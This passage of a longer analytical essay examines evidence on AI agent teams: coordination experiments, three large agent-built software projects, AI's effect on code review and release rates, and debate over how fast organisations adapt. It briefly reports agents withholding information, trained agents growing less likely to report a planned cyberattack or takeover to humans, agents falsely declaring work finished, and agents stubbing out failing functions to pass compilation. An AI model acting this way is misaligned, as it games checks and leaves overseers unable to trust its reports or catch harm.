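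Wu and colleagues' result doesn't show that eight is the best size for a team. Tokens per agent fall whenever a new member adds fewer tokens to the total than the existing members use on average. Suppose one agent builds an application with 20,000 tokens and a team of eight uses 80,000 for the same one. The team uses half as many tokens per agent but four times as many in total. Adding an agent that did almost nothing would lower the average further. The measure also leaves out how long the work took and whether the application worked, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

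A separate test on five applications measured the speed and quality of a team with specialised roles and a coordinator. The team completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used almost the same number of tokens. But it took 215 seconds on average, compared with 160 for Claude Code, mostly because of one application that took it twice as long. Compared with MetaGPT, which also gives agents specialised roles, the team completed 84% of the functions to MetaGPT's 51%, but took nearly six times as long and used four times as many tokens.

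### Whether better communication would be enough

People who expect AI systems to coordinate well can reply that these are early systems with little training in teamwork. The agents also sent each other text, whereas Patel's prediction that copies would never miscommunicate depends on the copies exchanging internal codes. Kim and colleagues accept that exchanging such codes could change their results, because writing everything out is slow and expensive.

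This is a reasonable reply to anyone who treats the measured coordination overhead as permanent. But proponents still have no evidence that the overhead will disappear, and the existing results give some reason for doubt. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what, was 12.4% in hybrid teams and only 1.8% in centralised ones. Teams made up of copies of the same model still had these failures, and had them much more often when the team's structure was complicated.

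Faster communication also doesn't help if an agent doesn't pass on what it knows. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes experiments in which researchers told several models to maximise their group's revenue, and the models lost nothing by helping one another. Groups using OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while groups using the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. The researchers automated one side of the communication to distinguish agents that couldn't cooperate from those that could but didn't. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small incentives to share improved their results, and explicit procedures helped models that lacked the necessary skill. Agents given the same instruction evidently don't always act as if they had the same goal.

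Newer models also have trouble combining their work. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as orchestrators that could create other agents and assign them work. The models were better at dividing up a task and delegating it than at putting the results together. Running more agents at once didn't necessarily save more time, because some waited for others or repeated their work.

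*AgentWorld* (2026) reports a related problem in tasks where agents had to build, trade and survive together. Even for Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four main models, fewer than a third of the agents' actions contributed to success. That figure counts every action in a failed task as useless, so it reflects the failure rate as well as wasted effort. In the tasks GPT-5 Mini failed, 26% of its actions were chatting.

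### Training for teamwork

Training can reduce some of these coordination problems. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a small organisation. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight other copies as specialists. The copies share files, post on a message board and can read one another's work. The teams trained under a time limit, which favoured those that divided the work well.

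Every member received the same credit for the team's result. Richard Ngo had expected training to be difficult when nobody knows which copy deserves the credit, but this simple method worked, at least for teams of up to nine. During training, the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of attempts in which one agent reviewed another's work also rose, from 40% to 67%, and on software tasks the chief executive appointed more team leaders.

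Two models without this training scored lower when working in the same organisation than when working alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. The trained model did better as a team than alone on 12 of the 16, gaining an average of 3.6 percentage points. On a test of difficult mathematical proofs, its score rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. Teams gave no advantage on coding benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) likewise reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. Real software projects involve much more than these tests cover, including code that many people and agents have to maintain.

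Much of the team's gain came from using more tokens, since a single copy allowed to use as many tokens as the whole team recovered about four fifths of the improvement. But the team reached similar scores in about a third of the calculated time. Selecting the best answer from eight copies that worked separately also gave similar scores, but took nearly twice as long as the team. On longer tasks, teams started slowly while they hired and planned, and some overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours.

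These results are more favourable to the argument about speed than those of Kim and colleagues. An experiment that fixes the number of tokens and counts completed tasks can miss a team's main advantage, that several agents can use those tokens at the same time. The gain is still limited to working time and internal coordination time, so permits and construction for the desalination plant would take as long as before.

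Other training methods may help agents communicate better. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a method that rewards agents for passing on useful information. Three small models trained this way improved on all seven collaboration tasks not used in their training, and improved more than models rewarded only for the team's final result. On a task that required agents to combine facts from different paragraphs, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 8.2 percentage points.

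There is less evidence about the most capable models. Zarov and colleagues deliberately used a less capable one. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to direct up to 100 other agents over 1,500 steps, and reports 300 agents and 4,000 steps for its successor, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). These figures show how large a team the models can direct, but not how much better a large team performs than a smaller one or a single agent. In Gao and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2.5 ran the most agents at once but came ninth out of ten orchestrators in average accuracy. It might have done better in the system Moonshot trained it to use.

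OpenAI has used many more agents, with around 10,000 running at once in the group that produced its final proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Zarov and colleagues cite this as an example of how large such systems can grow. But without a comparison with 100 or 1,000 agents, nobody outside the company can tell how much the extra ones contributed. No laboratory seems to have published a controlled comparison of a frontier model with and without training for teamwork, so it is unclear how much such training would help the best models.

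Training agents to work well with each other may make them worse at keeping people informed. Zarov and colleagues tested their model in scenarios where other agents planned a cyberattack, tried to take control from people or asked engineers to sign a falsified safety report. The agents almost always refused to take part. But as training went on, they became less likely to report the cyberattack or the attempted takeover to a human. The researchers suspect this happened because training never rewarded reports to anyone outside the team, although they didn't test that explanation. If they are right, developers could reward such reports too, but agents would have to spend time writing them and somebody would have to read them.

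## Large software projects carried out by many agents

Most tasks in the controlled experiments were small enough for one agent to attempt alone. Since early 2026, software companies have used dozens or hundreds of agents on single projects that would take a human team months. Engineers who ran three of these projects have published detailed accounts. These are good evidence of how agents get in each other's way, because the engineers had little reason to invent failures, but weaker evidence of speed, because nobody had a human team do the same work for comparison and all three engineers work for companies that sell AI coding tools.

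### Three projects

Bun is a set of tools for running and testing programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes with memory kept causing crashes. In May 2026 he had agents translate it into Rust, a language that rules out many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had bought Bun and that Sumner used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

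*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a processor can carry out. He wanted it to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a larger project, in which Wilson Lin, an engineer at the code editor company Cursor, had hundreds of agents build a web browser.

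| | Bun port | C compiler | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | About 64 at the peak | 16 | Several hundred |
| Duration | 11 days | Two weeks | About a week |
| Cost | About $165,000 | Just under $20,000 | Not published |
| Size of the result | About 1 million lines added | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines |
| Main human role | Setting translation rules, watching the agents and changing their instructions | Designing tests and the agents' working environment | Writing the instructions and designing the team |

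The dollar figures are what using the models would cost at list prices, excluding the engineers' time. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude before any agent wrote code, then tried the rules on three files. He watched the agents for most of the 11 days. Lin's browser agents needed no intervention during their final week, but only because Cursor had already tried and discarded several ways of organising them.

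### Dividing the work

Sumner's port was the easiest to divide because Bun consisted of 1,448 Zig files, and agents could translate each into its own Rust file. In each group of four agents, one wrote the code, two looked for faults and the last applied the corrections. About 50 automated workflows took the project from translation to compiling and then to passing the tests.

The reviewers saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case they noticed that some code would release the same memory twice, although it had compiled cleanly. Copies of one model can evidently catch some of each other's mistakes if they see different information and have different jobs. Sumner doesn't report how many mistakes both reviewers missed.

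Carlini used no central coordinator. Each agent picked what seemed the most obvious next problem and claimed it by creating a text file named after the task. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that stored the shared code made the second agent choose a different one. Carlini also gave a few agents ongoing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

Cursor first tried a similar arrangement among equals, which failed. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing and recorded its own choice there. A lock on the file let only one agent change it at a time. Agents held the lock for too long or never released it, and 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three.

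Suppose a task takes an agent ten minutes, and the agent needs the shared lock for four of those minutes. However many agents the team has, it can finish at most one task every four minutes, the same output as 2.5 agents working without delays. Carlini's agents probably avoided this limit because every task had its own lock, so an agent was delayed only if it tried to take a task that another agent already had.

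### Hard tasks and planners

Cursor next let agents read the shared file freely, and rejected an agent's update only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents kept making small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts of the browser. Unlike free riders, they had nothing to gain by leaving the hard work to others. Lin attributes their behaviour to the lack of structure, since no agent was responsible for the whole project.

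Lin's solution was to separate planners from workers. *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the final version, in which a main planner divides the project into parts and can give a large part to another planner, which may divide it again. Each worker takes one task, completes it in its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested it. Workers don't communicate with one another and have no information about the wider project.

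Two earlier versions of Cursor's system had failed because too much depended on one agent. The first gave a single lead agent so many jobs that it sometimes stopped assigning work or declared the project finished when it wasn't. The second had an "integrator" agent that checked all code before it entered the project, which left hundreds of worker agents waiting. Cursor removed the integrator and let workers merge their own changes.

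The planners in between are much like the middle managers that a company of copies was expected not to need. Lin compares the arrangement to some human software teams and thinks it may be the right structure for such projects. But his agents learned to write code from human work, so the resemblance isn't very strong evidence that every large team needs this structure.

### Overwriting and repeating each other's work

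About two minutes after Sumner's agents began translating the full set of files, they started to undo one another's work. Several shared a folder, and one ran a command that set aside every unsaved change in it, including the others' changes. Another ran a command that discarded unsaved changes. Sumner banned these commands and made four copies of the project, with 16 agents working in each, because a separate copy for every agent would have filled the disk.

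Carlini's 16 agents got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel. Until then they had been fixing hundreds of separate test failures, which were easy to divide among them. The kernel is a single program that either works or doesn't, so all 16 ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, making no more progress than one agent would have.

The remedy was to compare the new compiler with GCC, an established compiler that Carlini could trust:

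1. GCC compiles most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handles the rest.
2. If the kernel fails, the fault probably comes from the files that the new compiler handled.
3. An agent gives some of those files back to GCC and tries again, until it finds the file that causes the failure.

Halving the number of suspect files with each test finds one bad file among 100 in about seven tests. The agents drew different files, so they found different faults and could work on them at the same time. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding these pairs took further tests.

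Another reason the browser agents worked on the same fault at once was that Cursor at first required error-free code every time an agent saved a change. A single typo could then halt the whole project while many agents tried to correct it. Cursor decided to tolerate a small number of errors, which agents fixed as they found them, and to plan for a final clean-up before any release. Lin says the number of errors stayed small and steady, rather than growing as it can in teams whose members never check one another.

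People designed all of this cooperation, but large-scale cooperation can also arise without anyone planning it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July about 1,200 agents meant to work separately began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined a common effort.

### The same models in a better organisation

Later in 2026, Cursor came closer to a controlled comparison. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin reports how an old and a new version of Cursor's agent team each tried to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Both versions used the same models and had four hours. Cursor graded the results on a large set of database queries that the agents never saw.

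In the new version, planners had to settle design questions themselves, and no two planners could decide the same question. If two agents changed the same lines of code, a neutral third agent resolved the conflict. Agents could also flag files that had grown too large, and no agent could add to those files until another agent split them.

With the model Grok 4.5, the old team saved 68,000 sets of changes in two hours, about 70 times the new team's rate. Most of this activity seems to have been wasted. The old team had more than 70,000 conflicts before Cursor paused it, and its planners had created three separate packages for the same database language. The new team had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and answered 80% of the queries correctly. Across the four combinations of models Cursor tried, new teams scored between 73% and 85% after four hours, while old teams scored between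 11% and 77%.

So organisation can matter a great deal even when the models and the goal stay the same. The comparison can't show which of the changes helped most, because Cursor made them all together and reports one run for each combination. Cursor also ran the comparison on its own system, and nobody else has repeated it.

The results suggest that the amount of code a team writes is a poor measure of its work. With Fable 5 as planner, both the old and the new team eventually passed every test, but the old team used 64,305 lines for the core of the database and the new team used 9,908. The browser's million lines are therefore weak evidence of how much the agents achieved.

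The costs are consistent with Patel's guess that an automated company would spend most on the agent in charge. When Claude Opus 4.8 planned and a cheaper model did the rest, the planner produced a small fraction of the tokens but accounted for about two thirds of the $1,339 cost. Using GPT-5.5 for both roles cost $10,565 and gave similar quality.

### What remained faulty

None of the three projects produced flawless software, but the port came closest. Sumner knew of 19 things that worked in the old version of Bun but broke in the new one, and he says the team has fixed them all. In one case, an agent had left in a temporary number that lowered the limit on stored long file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which real projects exceeded. About 4% of the Rust code is also in sections marked "unsafe", where the language can't check all memory use.

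There is some outside evidence that the new version works. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files from the port, so Anthropic is running the new Bun on its customers' computers. Prisma, a database company, could reproduce a memory leak in the old version but not in the new one.

Carlini's compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites he used and could build a working Linux. But the programs it produced were less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off, and it relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Carlini tried hard to remove such limits, but new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Willison reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

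The browser was the least finished. Lin calls it a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software". An early version couldn't run JavaScript, and its design turned out to be unsuitable for a full browser. Lin blames his instructions for this. He had asked the agents to implement web standards without saying which parts mattered, and they spent time on features that hardly anyone uses.

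### Why software suits such teams

Bun's test suite makes over a million checks. It was written in a third language, so Sumner could run it on both the old and new versions. Two agents that disagree about a piece of code can run the tests instead of arguing, and the next agent can see from a failed test what to fix. When Sumner's agents first tried to compile the translated code, they got about 16,000 error messages, which the system sorted by package and divided among 64 agents.

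Another advantage of a port is that the old program already settles almost every question about what the new one should do. Anthropic gives both reasons in its guide to such projects, and adds that the work splits into thousands of units that agents can handle at the same time. The guide also describes a port without suitable tests, in which Mike Krieger, who co-leads a product group at Anthropic, had agents turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Claude wrote a script that ran both programs through seven realistic situations and compared their behaviour.

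However, tests catch only the problems they check for. Some of Sumner's agents, told to get every package to compile, replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. The compiler accepted these, and Sumner had to change the reviewers' instructions to stop this. Carlini warns that people may see the tests pass and assume that the job is done. A town planning a new square has no test suite, and its residents may disagree about what would count as success.

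Changing software also requires little permission. Sumner made the Rust version the main one himself, and anyone who distrusted it could stay with the old release. But he depended on Fable, a model that others could withdraw. Gergely mentions in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that American export controls later made Fable unavailable for a while.

Physical delays in software projects are short, and some can be removed by reorganising code, an option few other industries have. One slow search could freeze the disk on Sumner's machine for minutes, and hundreds of browser agents compiling code at once kept Cursor's disks so busy that the whole team was held back. After the agents split the browser into smaller packages, they spent far less time waiting and worked several times faster.

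Building a new product seems to take longer even when the result is just as large. OpenAI describes a project that began with no human-written code and reached about a million lines after five months, with three engineers directing the agents. The gap between five months and 11 days can't all be due to the missing specification, because the project began with GPT-5, a much weaker model than Fable 5, and line counts are a poor measure. But the engineers also had to decide what they wanted, which Sumner mostly didn't have to do.

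### What people would have needed

Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have taken about a year. If so, the agents were 33 times faster. He knows Bun better than anybody, but he also works for the company that sells the model. His estimate could be too low, because human rewrites tend to overrun. Gergely describes how a nine-month rewrite can grow to two years or more as other engineers keep adding features to the old program and the new one has to copy them.

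The comparison also depends on which date counts as the end of the project. *Bun 1.4* (2026), which announces the first full release in Rust, is dated 20 August, 98 days after the agents' work became the main version. If a port by people had needed the same 98 days, it would have taken 463 days in total, compared with 109 for the agents, which would make the agents about four times faster. This probably understates their advantage, because the team used part of that time to add unrelated features, and Claude Code was already running the new version in June. But some of the time went to security reviews and trial use, which would have been worth doing whoever wrote the code.

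Estimates of the savings vary even more. Gergely compares the $165,000 bill to one year's basic salary for an American software engineer, so three engineers would have cost about three times as much for a year. Anthropic's guide says that porting a million lines used to cost $3 million to $4 million over four years, or about 18 to 24 times the bill. There is little to compare for the other two projects. Carlini says only that the compiler cost a fraction of what he would have needed to write it himself, and Lin says only that such projects typically take human teams months.

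Much of the speed came from running many agents at once. If all 64 had run day and night for 11 days, they would have worked for about 17,000 hours. Three engineers work roughly 6,000 hours in a year. The agents' actual total was lower, because 64 was the peak and the machine sometimes stalled, but each agent doesn't seem to have worked much faster on the port than an engineer would have.

A company could in principle divide 1,448 files among 64 people, but it would have to find 64 engineers who knew both languages, teach them how Bun works and let them go after 11 days. Sumner could start 64 copies of an AI agent that had all read the same rules, and he didn't have to persuade them to join or to give up other plans. He couldn't read a million lines himself, so he checked samples and relied on tests and reviewing agents for the rest. A company that insists on human review of every change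 could not work this way.

Most companies would probably never have attempted the port by hand. Sumner says his team would not have stopped all other work for a year to do it, and would have kept fixing memory faults one at a time. For projects like that, the "33 times faster" figure compares the agents' speed with that of manual work nobody was going to do.

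## AI agents in companies where people still review and decide

Jarred Sumner could accept a million lines of code that no person had read in full because he was in charge of Bun and had a large set of tests to check the code. An engineer in an ordinary company usually needs colleagues to review a change, a manager to decide whether to release it, and customers who want to use it. Agents can speed up the engineer's work without speeding up the review, the release decision or customers' adoption of the change.

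### A company that asked for twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review and ask to have corrected before somebody merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

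The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company reached its target only in the tenth month, and the announcement itself had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI tools and kept rising as they used them more.

AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. He et al. compared developers who had adopted AI with their colleagues in the same month, and estimated that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18% over the whole period, and neither gain was clearly distinguishable from zero. But those methods treat any company-wide rise as unrelated to AI, which probably understates AI's effect when most of the company was using it.

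The engineers don't seem to have cut their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, or from less than $2 to about $19 per pull request. These figures don't measure how much the additional code was worth to the company.

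### What happened to review

The company was also growing, so its total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
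| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed a larger number of pull requests but a smaller share of them, because the total grew faster than reviewing did. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number that got a written comment from a person rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed at all rose from about 11 to 99.

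Careful review also didn't get faster. Among changes that received a person's comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 hours at the worst point and 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered sooner because more changes went through without a person's comments. Pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

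Time spent on review by colleagues is internal coordination time, and this company cut it mainly by skipping some of the review. So far there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo fell slightly, and a change's author was not unusually likely to fix bugs soon after merging AI-written code. But He and colleagues had no data on outages, and a security hole may go unnoticed for years. Some of the old review was probably unnecessary, as some of the paperwork for medical trials was before the pandemic, but nobody can yet say which part.

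He and colleagues think their estimates are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The company was enthusiastic about AI, put no limit on spending and had a public target. It also had a lot of new code, and adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects started since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. Even in this company, 77 of the 564 regular developers showed no sign of using the tools. The bound applies to the models of that period, though, and better ones could produce larger gains.

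Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, also merge a lot of AI-written code without visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, although maintainers may have read some without recording it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that when people used AI, newcomers to a project got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members, whereas newcomers waited longer when people worked without AI.

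It's harder to show that AI caused the decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests throughout the period studied, but the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors with the strongest signs of automation, fewer than 30% of changes were reviewed, but the rate for this group was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

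### From written code to used software

After a pull request, several steps remain before customers can use the code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured those later steps too. They tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. They chose matches from the earlier year because many people who appear not to use AI use it privately.

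The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises as they work, and agents that work alone until a task is finished.

| Measure | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

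Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The increase was much larger for lines of code than for files, perhaps partly because AI writes longer code for the same job. It was also larger for pull requests than for projects and releases, which is more interesting because people control more of the work at those later stages.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. How much of a gain gets through depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, extra code is useless without extra reviewing. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is low. If the input to a stage grows by a factor A while human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

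(s × A^(−3) + 1 − s)^(−1/3)

where s is the percentage by which output would rise if the input rose by 1%, starting from the old level. The −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1)/0.25.

If s is 0.5, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%, 2.8 times as much raises it by 24%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%. If the company also doubled the human effort at that stage, twice as much code would double the output. On this model, a company that already has a coding agent would gain far more from finding reviewers than from buying a faster agent.

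The model assumes that people keep spending the same effort on each stage, but a developer who no longer types code can spend that time reviewing it. Counting releases could also understate the gain, since a team that publishes a new version every month may now put more into each one. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have adopted them just as a busy project began. Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by matching people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, but couldn't remove it entirely.

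GitHub recorded about a billion commits in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Little of this growth has reached users. Demirer and colleagues examined four software marketplaces and found a sharp rise in new apps on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, a milder one on Google Play and little change on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience.

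The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover the good ones, and the data can't show which. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies build for themselves or sell to other companies. If a firm used agents to write its own stock-control program, it would be better off, but these figures would not include the gain.

### Inside an AI company

AI developers know the tools well and have more reason than anyone to remove these bottlenecks, since faster development would help them build better models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

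Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. In March, 130 of its research staff estimated how much they produced with its best model compared with what they would have produced without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. People are not very reliable at guessing how they would have managed without a tool, especially one their employer makes.

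Making each person four times faster need not make the whole company four times faster. If half the time on a research project is spent waiting for experiments, reviews and decisions, and staff do only the other half four times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.6. Some of that wait depends on computing power. A training run can take three weeks on the available chips even if an agent wrote its code in a minute.

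In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report from July 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers and did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". A substantial speedup could still fall below that threshold.

The judgement is partly subjective too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had already reached the top of most of its tests. To tell whether AI has doubled its pace, a company would need to know how fast it would have moved without AI, and Anthropic has no otherwise identical company working without AI to compare itself with.

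Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it. The Next Web reports that this has already happened. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change before it can merge. The company tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer is useful, but it would still have missed most of them. Claude also now writes most of the code, so as the reviewer it may miss the same mistakes it made as the author.

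People also still make most of the decisions about what to work on. At Anthropic, staff decide which experiments to run and which results to trust. The company tested whether Claude could help, using 129 research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn. Given only the work up to that point, its models had to suggest the next step. In April 2026 the best model's suggestion beat the person's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model the previous November. The test covered only moments when the person had chosen badly, so the result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement overall. It does suggest that human judgement about what to work on could also become less of a bottleneck.

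### How fast organisations can learn

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the general case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish progress in AI from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their buildings, machines and jobs to suit electric power. A study by He and colleagues found something similar on a much shorter timescale. Most of the gain they measured came from months of using the tools, not from getting them.

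In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Narayanan debated this argument with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk. Narayanan's main claim was that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing tasks inside real organisations. An agent that books travel, for example, has to cope with a fare that changes during payment or a passenger whose passport has a different surname. It can learn from such cases only when they occur, and customers may not want it to practise on their bookings. People are also more cautious about expensive mistakes, such as a shopping agent buying the wrong sofa, than about a poor research summary that wastes an hour.

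Cotra replied that AI systems might learn most of what they need elsewhere. After ten million attempts at video games and other simulated tasks, a system might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work instead of ten million. If a law firm handles 2,000 cases a year, a thousand firms sharing all their records would take five years to supply ten million examples, but less than two days to supply 10,000. Narayanan accepted that strong transfer of this kind would count heavily against his speed limit.

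They also disagreed about reliability. Narayanan thought the gap between what agents can do and what they can do reliably would most likely take a long time to close, though he didn't consider this logically necessary. Cotra suspected most of the gap came from one or two missing abilities, such as noticing one's own mistakes and learning from few examples. Once AI systems had those, their reliability might improve in many jobs at once.

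Coding agents have improved quickly, but their progress doesn't settle whether AI systems can learn practical jobs through transfer. Code is unusually easy to collect and test automatically, so these agents haven't had to rely much on transfer. A better test would be a system that learned some other practical job almost entirely in a laboratory. Narayanan suggested planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

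Cotra argued that even if Narayanan is right about most organisations, the slowest ones may not matter much for risk. Replacing every job would take a long time because fields such as medicine and law are heavily regulated. But the first dangerous use needs only one actor, and people with harmful aims won't wait for regulators or worry about customers' preferences. Narayanan replied that society already faces threats such as engineered pandemics without AI, and that it is unclear how much AI adds to them. He would rather tighten other controls, such as those on the materials needed to make a virus.

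Cotra was also worried that AI companies would use their systems mainly to speed up their own research and would neglect ordinary products. The outside world would then see little change until very capable systems arrived all at once. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believed much of the learning has to come from customers using the systems. But he said his views would change substantially if he saw AI companies giving AI systems broad authority, for example to lead teams, make purchases or control large sums of money.

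Anthropic's figures meet part of that test. Its engineers now let Claude write most of their code and often choose the method, which is a lot of deference in one department. The engineers still set the goals, and the figures don't cover purchasing or budgets. The figures also show Anthropic's own work changing faster than its customers' work, as Cotra feared, although Anthropic still sells its products widely.

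### Companies built around AI

New organisations might instead replace old ones, so that the old ones never need to adapt. A company founded today could give agents most of the work from the start and have a few people direct them. Anthropic predicts that a company of 100 people will increasingly be able to do the work of one with 1,000.

Such a company would avoid some delays. Its staff would have no old way of working to unlearn, and nobody would have to defend a job that agents had taken over. Its code would also be new. He and colleagues' company made much larger gains in its recent projects, which suggests that new code helps, although those projects also used more modern technology. The founders could decide on the first day which changes a person must read, instead of letting review decline as the queue grows. They would still face the consequences of any mistake their automated reviewers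 missed.

Delays from customers, liability and regulation are harder to avoid. Suppose an established company takes 20 months to launch a new payroll service, with ten months for building it, four for internal approvals and six for a trial by its first large customer. A new company builds the same service in one month and approves it immediately, but the customer's trial still takes six months. The new company finishes in seven months, nearly three times as fast. Making its agents faster could save at most one more month.

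The customer might well want longer than six months from a company it has never heard of. If the software underpays 3,000 people, the customer will expect compensation, and a firm with five employees may not have the money. An insurer could take on that risk, but it would first want to see a track record. In lending or medicine, a start-up also has to satisfy regulators, who are unlikely to waive the rules for a firm staffed mostly by agents. Patel's fully automated firm would face the same customers, insurers and regulators.

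Narayanan doubted that an AI could be "good at running a company", because success depends on having an edge over rivals, who can all use the same AI. Cotra agreed that the standard for success would keep rising, but thought this could push people out of decisions anyway. If every other company lets its AI set strategy, a chief executive who insists on understanding each decision may be too slow to compete, and might keep the title while approving whatever the AI recommends. Internal coordination would then take much less time. Narayanan also expected companies to rely on AI this heavily, but over decades.

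No one seems to have carefully compared companies built around AI with their older rivals yet. App marketplaces offer some indirect evidence, since almost anyone with a coding agent can now publish an app without joining an established company. Many more people have done so, but total use of new apps hasn't risen. This suggests that making products easier to build doesn't by itself bring customers.

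New companies, however, can choose where to compete. They will probably do best in markets such as simple design tools or games, where mistakes do little harm and customers can switch in an afternoon. In healthcare and banking, an established company may find it easier to buy a successful start-up than to imitate it. The start-up would then gain the buyer's customers and reputation, but its agents' work might have to go through the buyer's review process.

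## Power lines and data centres: permission, land and politics

A start-up whose agents build a payroll service in a month must still wait for one customer to trial it. A power line needs the consent of far more people, many of whom will never use its electricity, and one line in the American Southwest took about 14 years to get it. By contrast, an AI company built a huge data centre in Memphis in four months, partly by running gas turbines before it had a permit for them.

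### Twenty years for a power line

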